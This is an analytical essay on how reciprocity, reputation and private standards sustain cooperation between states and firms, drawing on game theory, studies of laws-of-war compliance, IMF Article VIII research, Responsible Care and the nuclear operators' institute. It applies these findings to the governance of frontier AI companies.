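In a footnote to *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein argued that world politics rarely meets the conditions under which repeated play could produce cooperation without an agreement. Play has to go on indefinitely, he argued, but states can disappear, and they worry about their survival, so they must see the game as finite. He also thought the stakes were typically so high that, without an agreement, fear of exploitation would make states cheat.

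Stein's point about finite games draws on a standard argument. If both sides know which round is the last, they will cheat in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, so they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. But this argument requires a known final date. A state that may disappear at some unknown date is in a game with an uncertain end, which lowers d without making it zero. His observation therefore shows that restraint is harder, rather than impossible, for states that fear for their survival.

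The point about high stakes is stronger. The threshold formula leaves out the score for restraining oneself while the other side cheats, which is 0 in the fishing example. That score makes no difference if a country is sure its partner will begin by keeping the agreement, but it matters a great deal otherwise. Suppose d is 0.9, and a government thinks its partner will either keep the agreement as long as it does or cheat from the start. With the fishing scores, the government should try restraint if it sees at least a 6 per cent chance that its partner will keep the agreement. If it would lose 100 points instead of 1 by restraining itself while its partner cheats, it needs to be 86 per cent sure.

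In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that the prospect of future dealings, which they called the shadow of the future, depends on how far ahead governments look, how regular the stakes are, how reliable their information about each other is, and how quickly they learn of changes in each other's conduct. Governments can improve some of these conditions by agreement. They can also lower the stakes of each round. If two states with a hundred missiles each agree to scrap them all at once, a state that cheats will have a hundred missiles and the other will have none. If they agree to scrap ten at a time, a state that cheats in the first round will have a hundred against the other's ninety.

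Axelrod and Keohane conceded that cooperation is often harder in security than in trade. Trading partners expect to go on dealing with each other, and neither can usually eliminate the other with one move, whereas a surprise attack might decide a war. An irreversible AI lead would be more like the surprise attack. States also could not split the competition for that lead into small steps if a single secret effort could win it.

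Axelrod's best-known example of reciprocity is from the trenches of the First World War. Along quiet stretches of the Western Front, units that faced each other for weeks shelled at predictable times and avoided killing, against the orders of their high commands. Soldiers' lives were at stake, but each day's restraint risked little, and a unit that broke the truce could expect retaliation within hours. The truces weakened when commanders ordered raids, which units could not easily fake.

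Repetition does not guarantee restraint even when every condition is right. In a review of *Economic Games and Strategic Behavior*, Rasmusen (1999) recalled the "folk theorem" of game theory, under which infinitely repeated games have infinitely many equilibria. In the fishing example, cheating in every round is always one of them, because a country that expects the other to cheat for ever has no reason to hold back. The parties still need a way to reach the better equilibrium, so Stein was probably right that states with a great deal to lose need an agreement. The agreement can define cheating, make it quicker to discover and set out what each side can expect. It need not provide for punishment, because the threat of retaliation deters cheating.

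### False alarms and large groups

Permanent retaliation is a strong deterrent as long as nobody makes a mistake. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly accuses the other, the agreement has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty years, even if both sides are honest throughout.

In a chapter also called *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) explained why such mistakes are hard to correct. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred. No third party decides whether it was wilful or accidental, and the only remedy is to end the agreement.

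A milder policy is tit for tat, which means copying whatever the other side did in the previous round. It won the computer tournaments Axelrod held around 1980. A state using it cooperates again once the other side does, but a single mistake can set off repeated retaliation. If both sides use it and A wrongly thinks that B has cheated, A punishes B in the next round, B retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating. With the fishing scores, each then averages 2.5 a year instead of 3, until another mistake either ends the retaliation or makes it worse.

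The parties could instead retaliate for a fixed period and then start afresh. One round of mutual cheating is too short, because the cheater gains 2 immediately and values the later loss of 2 at less than 2. Two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.62. Fixed-period retaliation therefore lets the parties recover from mistakes, but it requires a higher d than the 0.5 needed under permanent retaliation. In some areas, states cannot limit a punishment to a short period. A country can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it, but a government that responds to a suspected breach by training a more powerful model will still have the model even if the suspicion turns out to be false.

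Reciprocity is also more likely to keep states to an agreement when they have a forum for asking questions before they retaliate. Under SALT I, the American and Soviet governments investigated suspicious silos and supposed laser attacks, and both proved to be false alarms. If the governments had retaliated immediately each time, the agreement might not have lasted its five years.

Mistaken accusations are more common in larger groups. If each member of an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly accused in a given year, the chance of at least one such accusation is 4 per cent with two members and 33 per cent with twenty.

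Axelrod and Keohane identified three further problems with punishment in groups. Members may be unable to tell who cheated or to punish only the cheat, and it may not be worthwhile for any one member to punish. Fishing has all three problems. If ten countries share a sea and one overfishes, the other nine can respond by overfishing too, but they would ruin the stock for themselves as well. If only one of them responds, the cheat will barely notice. Tariffs are easier to aim, since a government can raise them against the offender alone, but each government would still prefer that another bear the cost of a trade war. States that were not harmed may also remember the breach and avoid the cheat later, but this is an effect of reputation, which works differently from reciprocity.

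### Reciprocity in twentieth-century wars

War is a severe test of reciprocity because two states that are already fighting can hardly threaten each other with war for killing prisoners or using gas, and they have few peaceful dealings left to cut off. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow studied how warring states behaved and concluded that publicly accepted treaties give the parties a reason to enforce them through reciprocity.

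Morrow and Jo (2006) had described the data behind the study in *Compliance with the Laws of War*. Morrow's book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), uses the same data and gives more detail on the method and results. Morrow and Jo divided each war between states, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, into pairs of enemies that had actually fought each other. They merged allies under a single command, so they did not count Portugal separately in the First World War, when its troops fought under the British. For each pair, they recorded how each side treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners of war, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons.

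They relied mainly on historians and rated how severe and frequent the violations were, how clearly they broke the law and what part the central authorities had played. They also rated the quality of the evidence. Morrow multiplied the ratings for severity and frequency and grouped the results into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

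Enemies tended to behave alike. In a table of 1,066 cases that counts each pair in both directions, the two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 and were more than one level apart in only 76. This alone does not prove reciprocity, since a bitter war may lead both armies to commit more violations. Morrow therefore used statistical models that accounted for the issue, the balance of power and the number of deaths, and that tried to separate each side's effect on the other. The two sides' conduct was still linked, but only loosely. Morrow stressed that this was not tit for tat, because responses generally did not match the violations that provoked them.

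In the draft, states reciprocated 28 to 162 per cent more strongly when both sides had ratified the latest treaty on an issue than in other cases. When the enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance, a state's own conduct fell by about one level on the four-level scale. Joint ratification also made full compliance somewhat more likely, and it removed the tendency of stronger states to commit more violations.

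One would expect this pattern if each side learns from a treaty what the other regards as a breach. The law itself may also explain it. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces a long tradition under which the rules bind only parties with parallel commitments, and a party may suspend them when the other breaks them. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 moved away from this by forbidding reprisals against prisoners and the wounded, so some of the retaliation in Morrow's data was illegal.

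The finding on ratification needs caution because the difference between states that had ratified and those that had not appears only after adjusting for other factors. Pairs of states that accept the same treaty may also differ in ways the models do not account for. In the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union had not both ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. Most British and American prisoners survived. The treaty may have protected them, but Nazi racial ideology would have made the treatment of Soviet prisoners murderous even if both states had ratified.

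### Who was in a position to break the rules?

The subject of a rule affected compliance about as much as reciprocity did when both sides had ratified the treaty. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, and was worst on civilians. Morrow attributed this order to how easily individuals could break each rule. A soldier can use gas only if commanders hand it out, but a ship's captain can decide to leave survivors in the water, and anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender.

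The false-alarm problem arises on a battlefield when individuals can break a rule without orders, because the enemy cannot easily tell a government's policy from a failure of discipline. Even so, states reached high compliance in about two-thirds of the cases where individuals had committed the violations, while close to three-fifths of the cases of deliberate state policy fell into the two lowest levels of compliance.

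Chemical weapons may not deserve to rank first for compliance. Morrow and Jo recorded full compliance whenever specialist histories mentioned no use, and they assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons. Small wars in which neither army had any gas therefore count as full compliance. This also inflates the overall figure of 41 per cent.

A state also needs the means to retaliate. Morrow looked for pairs of opponents in which one side behaved well while the other committed frequent major violations, and in many of them the better-behaved side lacked the means to respond. North Korea, for example, could not bomb the cities of the countries that were bombing its own. He found only seven cases, all involving the treatment of the wounded, in which a side that could have retaliated seems to have chosen not to.

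A state that cannot retaliate in kind may take revenge in some other way. In 1942 Japan passed a law that made air raids on its territory punishable by death. At his trial, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, an intelligence officer at Fukuoka, said that the law was meant to deter further raids by frightening the mothers of American airmen. The raids continued, and in June 1945 American bombers burned down more than a fifth of Fukuoka's buildings. On 15 August, Sato and other officers heard the emperor announce the surrender on the radio. Although there were no more raids to deter, they then beheaded seventeen captured airmen.

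Morrow saw little sign that moral restraint alone kept states to the rules. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than democracies that had not, which had the worst record of all. If democracies had followed a norm for its own sake, ratification should have mattered less. Part of this result comes from aerial bombing, which no treaty in force covered and which democracies practised on a large scale. Leaving it out shrinks the gap between the two groups of democracies by about a third. Ratifying made little difference to a non-democracy's conduct unless its enemy had also ratified.

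Morrow and Jo's data cannot show how often reciprocity succeeds. They recorded the date of each side's first violation where they could, so it is often clear who broke a rule first. But they rated each side's conduct on an issue only once for the whole war, so the data do not show what reprisals followed or whether any restored restraint. When both sides obeyed a rule, they may have feared retaliation, or they may have had no wish to break it. The same doubt applies to the non-use of nuclear weapons, though Tannenwald could at least read what officials said in private.

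## When does reputation keep states to an agreement?

When a government breaks a trade agreement with Canada, Canada may raise its own tariffs in return. Japan, which lost nothing, may also ask that government for firmer guarantees before signing anything with it. Japan's response is an effect of reputation rather than reciprocity, because Japan only learned of the breach and now expects less of that government.

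Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, followed Keohane in separating governments' concern about bystanders from their concern about how the victim of a breach will respond. Their reason was practical. Publicising breaches should improve compliance if governments keep their word because of the first concern, but will change little if they have only the second.

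### The price of a broken promise

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gave reputation a central place in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumed that states are selfish and have no particular attachment to law. In Thompson's summary of the theory, such states may still comply because of reciprocity, fear of retaliation, or concern for their reputation, since they need to look trustworthy to find future partners. Guzman thought reciprocity and retaliation were weak in treaties with many members, so reputation mattered most there.

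A reputation, in this account, is other states' estimate of how likely a government is to keep its next promise. Suppose a partner would gain 4 from a deal if the government kept its promise and lose 16 if it didn't. A partner that puts the chance of compliance at 90 per cent expects to gain 2, so it signs. If news of a breach elsewhere lowers its estimate to 70 per cent, it expects to lose 2 and will refuse unless the government pays it at least 2 in advance. A government that would have earned 3 from the deal then keeps 1 at most. Over five such deals, ignoring any discount for delay, it loses at least 10, so breaking the promise is worthwhile only if it brings in more than that.

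How much reputation a state loses by breaking an agreement depends on what others can infer from the violation. Guzman expected the loss to be larger when the violation is serious, the rule is clear and many states know what happened. A government that breaks a promise in a desperate emergency reveals little about how it behaves in normal times. Keeping a promise also earns a government little credit when doing so is easy.

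Governments try to influence these judgements. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied how Sweden and Israel responded to accusations that they had violated the rules against torture. In their account, an accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident. It then tries to persuade others that it will behave better in future, by playing down what happened or recommitting to the rules.

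Brewster, in a review of Guzman's book, noted that reputation loses its force where past conduct is a poor guide to future conduct. A change of government can have that effect. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008) argued that none of Guzman's three mechanisms really applies to certain multilateral treaties, such as the one that created the International Criminal Court. Many governments that care little about a state's record on war crimes will still trade with it.

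### A judge without police

Bystanders can respond to a breach only if they hear of it and believe it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model of medieval commerce to work out what that requires. Merchants came from distant places, and no state could pursue a cheat across Europe.

In the model, an honest trade earns each merchant 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, while the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, each gets 0, as if they had not traded. When all merchants know one another's records, they can stay honest even if the same two rarely meet again, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. Milgrom and colleagues then considered the worst case, where everyone cheats because no two merchants ever meet twice and none hears about the others' trades.

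Adding a judge changes the result, even though the judge cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each round of trade now goes as follows:

1. Each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether his partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating may complain, at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, J.
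5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Merchants refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who did not consult the judge. Otherwise they trade honestly, complain if a partner cheats them, and pay any damages they owe. Nobody gains by departing from this behaviour as long as

(1 − Q)d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

Here d is again the weight a merchant gives to the next round, and f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay damages J, including any loss in transferring the goods or money. This cost must be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the judge will never hear of the offence. But if paying costs the cheat more than the left-hand side, the value of all his future trade, he will refuse to pay and leave.

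If complaining is cheap enough, some suitable penalty exists whenever

d ≥ (α − 1)/(α − Q).

When α is 2 and queries are free, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for the two countries that fished the same sea every year, where cheating also doubled a country's gain over mutual cheating. A free and reliable record can therefore make strangers as trustworthy as permanent neighbours. If a query costs half the profit of an honest trade, the threshold rises to 0.67.

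The system can survive much harsher conditions. In Milgrom and colleagues' most extreme example, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a query uses up a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. The cheat has to pay six times the profit from an honest trade for the victim to receive three times that profit, which just covers the cost of complaining. Merchants still stay honest if d is at least 0.9.

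The rule that only merchants who consulted the judge may complain also gives each merchant a selfish reason to check his partner's record. Without it, each would prefer to leave the checking to others, because checking helps to deter cheating against everyone. The rule lets the judge collect a fee even when there is no dispute. If everyone follows the strategy, nobody complains or pays damages, and the only running cost is the fee.

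A corrupt judge might threaten to report a false judgment against an honest merchant who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face further demands. They then refuse to pay and stop consulting the judge, who loses his fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking a cheat's money to hide a real judgment.

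### From merchants to states

Historians have challenged the example behind Milgrom and colleagues' model, the Champagne fairs. These fairs were the centre of western European trade around 1200, and officials admitted only merchants in good standing. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some research casts doubt on whether the "law merchant" existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that cheats caught at the fairs were locked up. The model's mathematics is unaffected, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants ever managed with reputation alone.

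The model suggests that reputation may work without an enforcer, but not without someone to collect information and pass it on. Accusations spread more easily among states than among medieval merchants, even without a paid record-keeper, because there are only about two hundred states and their diplomats talk constantly. But the judge in the model also finds out whether an accusation is true, and the other merchants believe him. States often have no such judge. Moscow could therefore deny the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar for years, and governments can deny cyberattacks. A rival's intelligence service may know the truth, but third parties have reason to doubt its word.

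A formal procedure can also weaken the effect of reputation. In the model, a merchant who cheats and then pays damages keeps a clean record. The damages still deter cheating when they exceed the profit from it, but treaties often set lower penalties. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster (2013) argued that formal remedies can displace reputational sanctions and so make an obligation easier to breach. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002 and removed them in December 2003, after losing at the WTO and before the European Union's threatened retaliation began. It had protected its steelmakers for 21 months and owed no compensation for that period.

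### Did IMF members keep their word because they had given it?

The best-known statistical test of reputation concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. If a company owes money to a foreign supplier, its government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF neither rewards it directly nor usually punishes violations.

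Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept Article VIII to convince investors and traders that they will keep their economies open. A government that broke this promise would then lose business. The promise is aimed mainly at private companies, not other states.

Simmons used yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII often broke their promise. They had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not accepted it. The Dominican Republic had accepted it but had restrictions in all 31 years.

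These groups differed in many ways, so Simmons used a logit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of an outcome. Among countries in similar economic circumstances, the estimated probability of restrictions was 69 per cent with an Article VIII commitment and 87 per cent without. The gap reached 27 percentage points two years after a country last imposed restrictions, but shrank to about 2 points after five years, by which time few countries in either group reimposed them.

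Other results fitted the idea that investors were watching. Governments were more likely to comply if others in their region did, and countries with a strong domestic rule of law complied more. IMF pressure was an unlikely explanation, since countries using IMF credit were more likely to impose restrictions. This evidence is indirect, because Simmons did not measure whether investors left countries that broke the promise.

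Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that signed were the ones already likely to comply. She compared measuring the treaty's effect to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

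Von Stein could not directly measure how committed a government was to open markets, so she used a method that allows unmeasured factors to influence both the decision to sign and later behaviour. It links three equations, one for which countries signed, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among the rest. By her estimate, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly served as a screen. Investors could tell which governments were serious because others would not go to the trouble of qualifying.

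Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen for states already inclined to comply and constrain those that sign. A government may also liberalise before signing to avoid starting out by breaking its word. Von Stein had anticipated this point. She found that signatories behaved best in the year they signed and less well afterwards, and that even decades before signing, future signatories differed from countries that never signed.

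Simmons and Hopkins also objected that von Stein had changed several features of the original analysis at once. When they ran her model with and without the correction for selection, the correction reduced the first-year effect only from 14 points to 10 and the second-year effect from 16 to 13, though the corrected second-year estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also argued that her method was statistically unsound. They then used matching to compare signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to those Simmons had first reported. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so it does not fully resolve von Stein's concern about hidden commitment to open markets.

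Signing probably made governments somewhat less likely to bring back restrictions just after lifting them. Estimates of whether the effect lasted longer depend heavily on the statistical model. The effect may also depend on who is in office. In a later study, Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and T. Camber Warren found that compliance changed when the executive shifted to the left or right, which supports Brewster's doubt about treating a state as one actor with one record.

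Whatever its size, the effect arose in a regime with a large organisation. The IMF's board interprets the rule, its staff consult regularly with governments, and it publishes data on each country's restrictions. Investors could look up a government's record, as the merchants in the model did by consulting the judge. Article VIII is therefore evidence about how reputation works when there is little enforcement, but not about how it works without an organisation.

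### One state, several reputations

Downs and Jones doubted that a broken promise is usually a sign that a government will break others, as the argument so far assumes. They noted that states keep some agreements much more reliably than others, and that other governments would be foolish to ignore the difference. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills. NATO officials knew about the UN debt and had no reason to worry about it.

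Downs and Jones started from the fact that the cost of keeping an agreement varies. Suppose it is normally 1 but rises to 5 in a recession. A government will always keep an agreement worth 10 to it, but in a recession it will break one worth 2. That breach tells a partner in the agreement worth 10 little about whether the government will keep that agreement. A breach of the more valuable agreement would be much more alarming to a partner in the lesser one, because any cost high enough to cause it would also lead the government to break the lesser agreement.

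A breach therefore damages a state's reputation only for agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. If a recession leads a government to raise tariffs, other states may doubt its other trade promises, but they learn little about whether it will test a nuclear weapon. Downs and Jones said the literature contained virtually no examples of a breach in one area ruining a state's reputation in every other. In 1999, for instance, the United States and its European allies fought together over Kosovo while quarrelling about trade in bananas.

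This weakens Keohane's argument that linking many issues discourages cheating. States sometimes punish a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating weapons inspection terms. Downs and Jones classed this as coercion, because the states imposing sanctions wanted to change Iraq's behaviour and had not concluded that it would also break its trade agreements. Somebody has to organise such a penalty and accept the losses from imposing it, whereas a reputational penalty results from each state acting in its own interest.

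The theory requires governments to judge how much others value each agreement and what might lead them to break it, and Downs and Jones conceded that real governments may not distinguish so finely. New states, and states with new regimes, don't yet have separate records for different agreements, so one breach may damage their reputation more widely. The examples are consistent with the theory but are weak tests of it, and nobody has measured how far the damage from a typical breach extends to a state's other agreements.

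### States that others cannot avoid

Downs and Jones concluded that in trade and alliances, where a government can choose whom to betray, reputation gives the most protection to large states, which need it least. Most states value their relations with a large state more than those with a small one. If a government breaks a promise to a large state, smaller partners therefore have reason to think they are at risk too, but large states learn little when it breaks a promise to a small one. The conclusion does not apply to an agreement such as a limit on pollution, because a breach there affects every member.

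A powerful state may also be hard to punish. In the earlier example, a partner refused a deal because it saw only a 70 per cent chance of compliance and so expected to lose 2. If nobody else sold what it needed, and going without would leave it 5 worse off, it would sign as long as it put the chance of compliance at 55 per cent or higher. The medieval judge would have had the same difficulty with a merchant who controlled all the wool, because the other merchants would have needed it too much to boycott him.

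In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Britain, France and Germany objected, but many of their largest companies pulled out of Iran because they could not risk losing American customers and banks. When talks resumed in 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, and American negotiators said they could not give one. The withdrawal did have consequences for the United States, but the clearest came from Iran, the injured party, rather than from third parties.

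States that depend on an unreliable partner can still ask for payment in advance, insist on inspections or slowly look for alternatives. These responses penalise a breach without ending the relationship. Like retaliation, they are unlikely to deter a government that expects a lasting lead in AI. Few countries could stop dealing with the United States or China if either broke an agreement.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that states that break security agreements face more than exclusion from future treaties. Other states may also treat a violation as a shared signal that the violator threatens them. Governments that would overlook an unreliable trading partner might still arm themselves or form alliances against a dangerous state. If exclusion were the only penalty, international law might be powerless when the stakes are high. Responding to a threat in this way also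 requires governments to agree that a violation has taken place.

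## Can private standards and company commitments do the work of a public body?

A handful of companies build the frontier AI models, and they can agree on rules, hire inspectors and shame one another without waiting for a treaty. Private standards are rules of conduct set by companies, professional bodies or standards bodies. A company can follow the same standard in every country where it works, so the standard can apply more widely than any single government's law. But adoption is voluntary, and a company that adopts a standard may still gain by not fully following it, much as a country may gain by overfishing.

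### Where a private standard gets its force

Private standards get much of their force from customers. A carmaker that buys parts only from certified suppliers makes the standard compulsory for them, and a government can do the same through procurement. But someone has to check that certified companies meet the standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certificate brings a company 10 in extra sales and that meeting the standard costs 4. A company that meets it keeps 6. A company that doesn't keeps 10 unless an auditor notices and withdraws the certificate, so compliance is more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. When companies grade themselves, that chance is close to zero. An outside auditor raises it, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to check less carefully.

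Insurers, whose own money is at stake, can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, and some businesses cannot operate without cover. Liability works similarly, because courts judge negligence partly by what careful companies in the same industry do. This test can also protect a company that follows a standard only on paper. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that after an accident a company can cite its membership of an industry scheme as proof that it followed accepted practice.

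A trade association can expel a member, but expulsion matters only if membership is valuable, and competition law limits how far rivals may punish each other. A standard has the most force when a state adopts it as law. In 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, endorsed a rule that made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they had been careful. Most American states accepted the rule within a few years, as the policy researcher Dean Ball recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

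### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code on safety and pollution, began in Canada in 1984. National associations now run it in nearly 70 economies, according to *Responsible Care®*, a page by the industry's international council, ICCA. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. People blamed chemical companies in general, so careful companies had a reason to want careless ones to improve. During the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the American association adopted the code in October 1989. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations had imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted.

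The American association's members, about 180 firms, had to take part. The codes listed more than a hundred management practices but set no targets. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but by no specified amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

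King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions data that American plants have to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

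That last difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the study is weak evidence that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could advertise real progress that Responsible Care had probably not caused. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could use the programme as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell which members did the work.

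Later studies estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a fall of 69 per cent. The estimate from a different statistical method was only 0.66 accidents per hundred plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

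The two results can be explained by who is harmed. A company that has an explosion loses equipment, production and perhaps workers, so it has reason to take good advice on avoiding one. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Responsible Care could spread know-how that its members already wanted, but it could do little to stop them from saving money in ways that harmed their neighbours.

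From 2005 the American programme required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at 1,460 plants before and after the change and finds no statistically significant effect. This weakens the case that adding auditors makes self-regulation work. However, companies already had reasons to prevent accidents, and auditors might have made more difference to pollution.

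### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants. One chief executive told his peers in a speech that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

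About every two years, the institute sends a team to grade each plant from 1 (best) to 5. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies. Once a year, the institute's president shows the grades to all the chief executives in a closed room, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

The institute can do more than embarrass companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which the institute wrote, the industry's mutual insurer receives the institute's inspection reports, and the results affect what companies pay for cover. If a company ignores a serious problem, the institute can go to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. If the institute learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, it must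 make sure that the NRC, which can shut a plant down, finds out.

All of this except suspension happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 the institute's inspectors found serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. Return visits, stern letters and a private meeting with the chief executive achieved little. The NRC then ordered the plant to close. The company submitted a plan to restart it, but a panel of industry executives convened by the institute condemned the plan and criticised the senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out the institute's reforms.

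American nuclear plants have improved since 1979. They produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91 per cent of it in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had performed worst, and no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island has followed. But every American operator belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak list other causes: mergers put more plants under experienced operators, and state regulators and wholesale electricity markets began to reward high output. Peach Bottom is better evidence of the institute's influence than the national averages, because one can see what the institute did there and how the company responded.

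Frontier AI is more competitive than nuclear power was when the institute began. Most of the institute's members were then local monopolies with regulated prices, so they had little to gain by running a risky plant and a great deal to lose. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing, because a plant with running costs of about $15 per megawatt-hour could now sell its output for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour when supplies were short. Such prices tempt the owner to postpone a safety shutdown. AI companies compete directly with each other, and the first to build a much better model may win a large market.

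A regulator in the background is not always enough. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks use their own models to assess much of their risk. The commission's chairman closed the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The nuclear institute, by contrast, sends in its own inspectors.

Nuclear operators avoided handing this work to a public body, but they still needed an organisation to do it, and the institute is a substantial one. It has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, more than many international bodies, and in 2025 it expected to borrow about 650 more people from the industry for short visits.

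After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators took the model abroad by setting up the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The American institute runs its Atlanta centre, whose members include all American nuclear utilities and two Chinese state-owned companies. Members accept inspections by engineers from other companies. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, where American and Chinese companies distrust each other at least as much. But according to the NRC's report, American export controls have increasingly limited what the institute can share with foreign members, and AI is subject to export controls too.

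### What AI companies have promised

Frontier AI companies are now subject to a mixture of promises, standards and laws.

| Arrangement | What companies have to do | Who checks | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Keep eight promises on testing, security and openness | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Run a system for managing AI risks | An auditor the company hires | Loss of the certificate |
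| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act, from 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| California's frontier AI law, from 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, 2026 | Set up safety teams and hire auditors | The auditors | No legal penalty |

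Seven companies made the first set of promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included letting outsiders test their models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish frameworks that set out what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

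Anthropic's framework defines "AI Safety Levels", and OpenAI's has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, for instance in helping people make biological weapons, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes one exception: Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the threshold without them. States practise the same kind of reciprocity, and it has the same weakness here, because one careless company can release the others from their promises.

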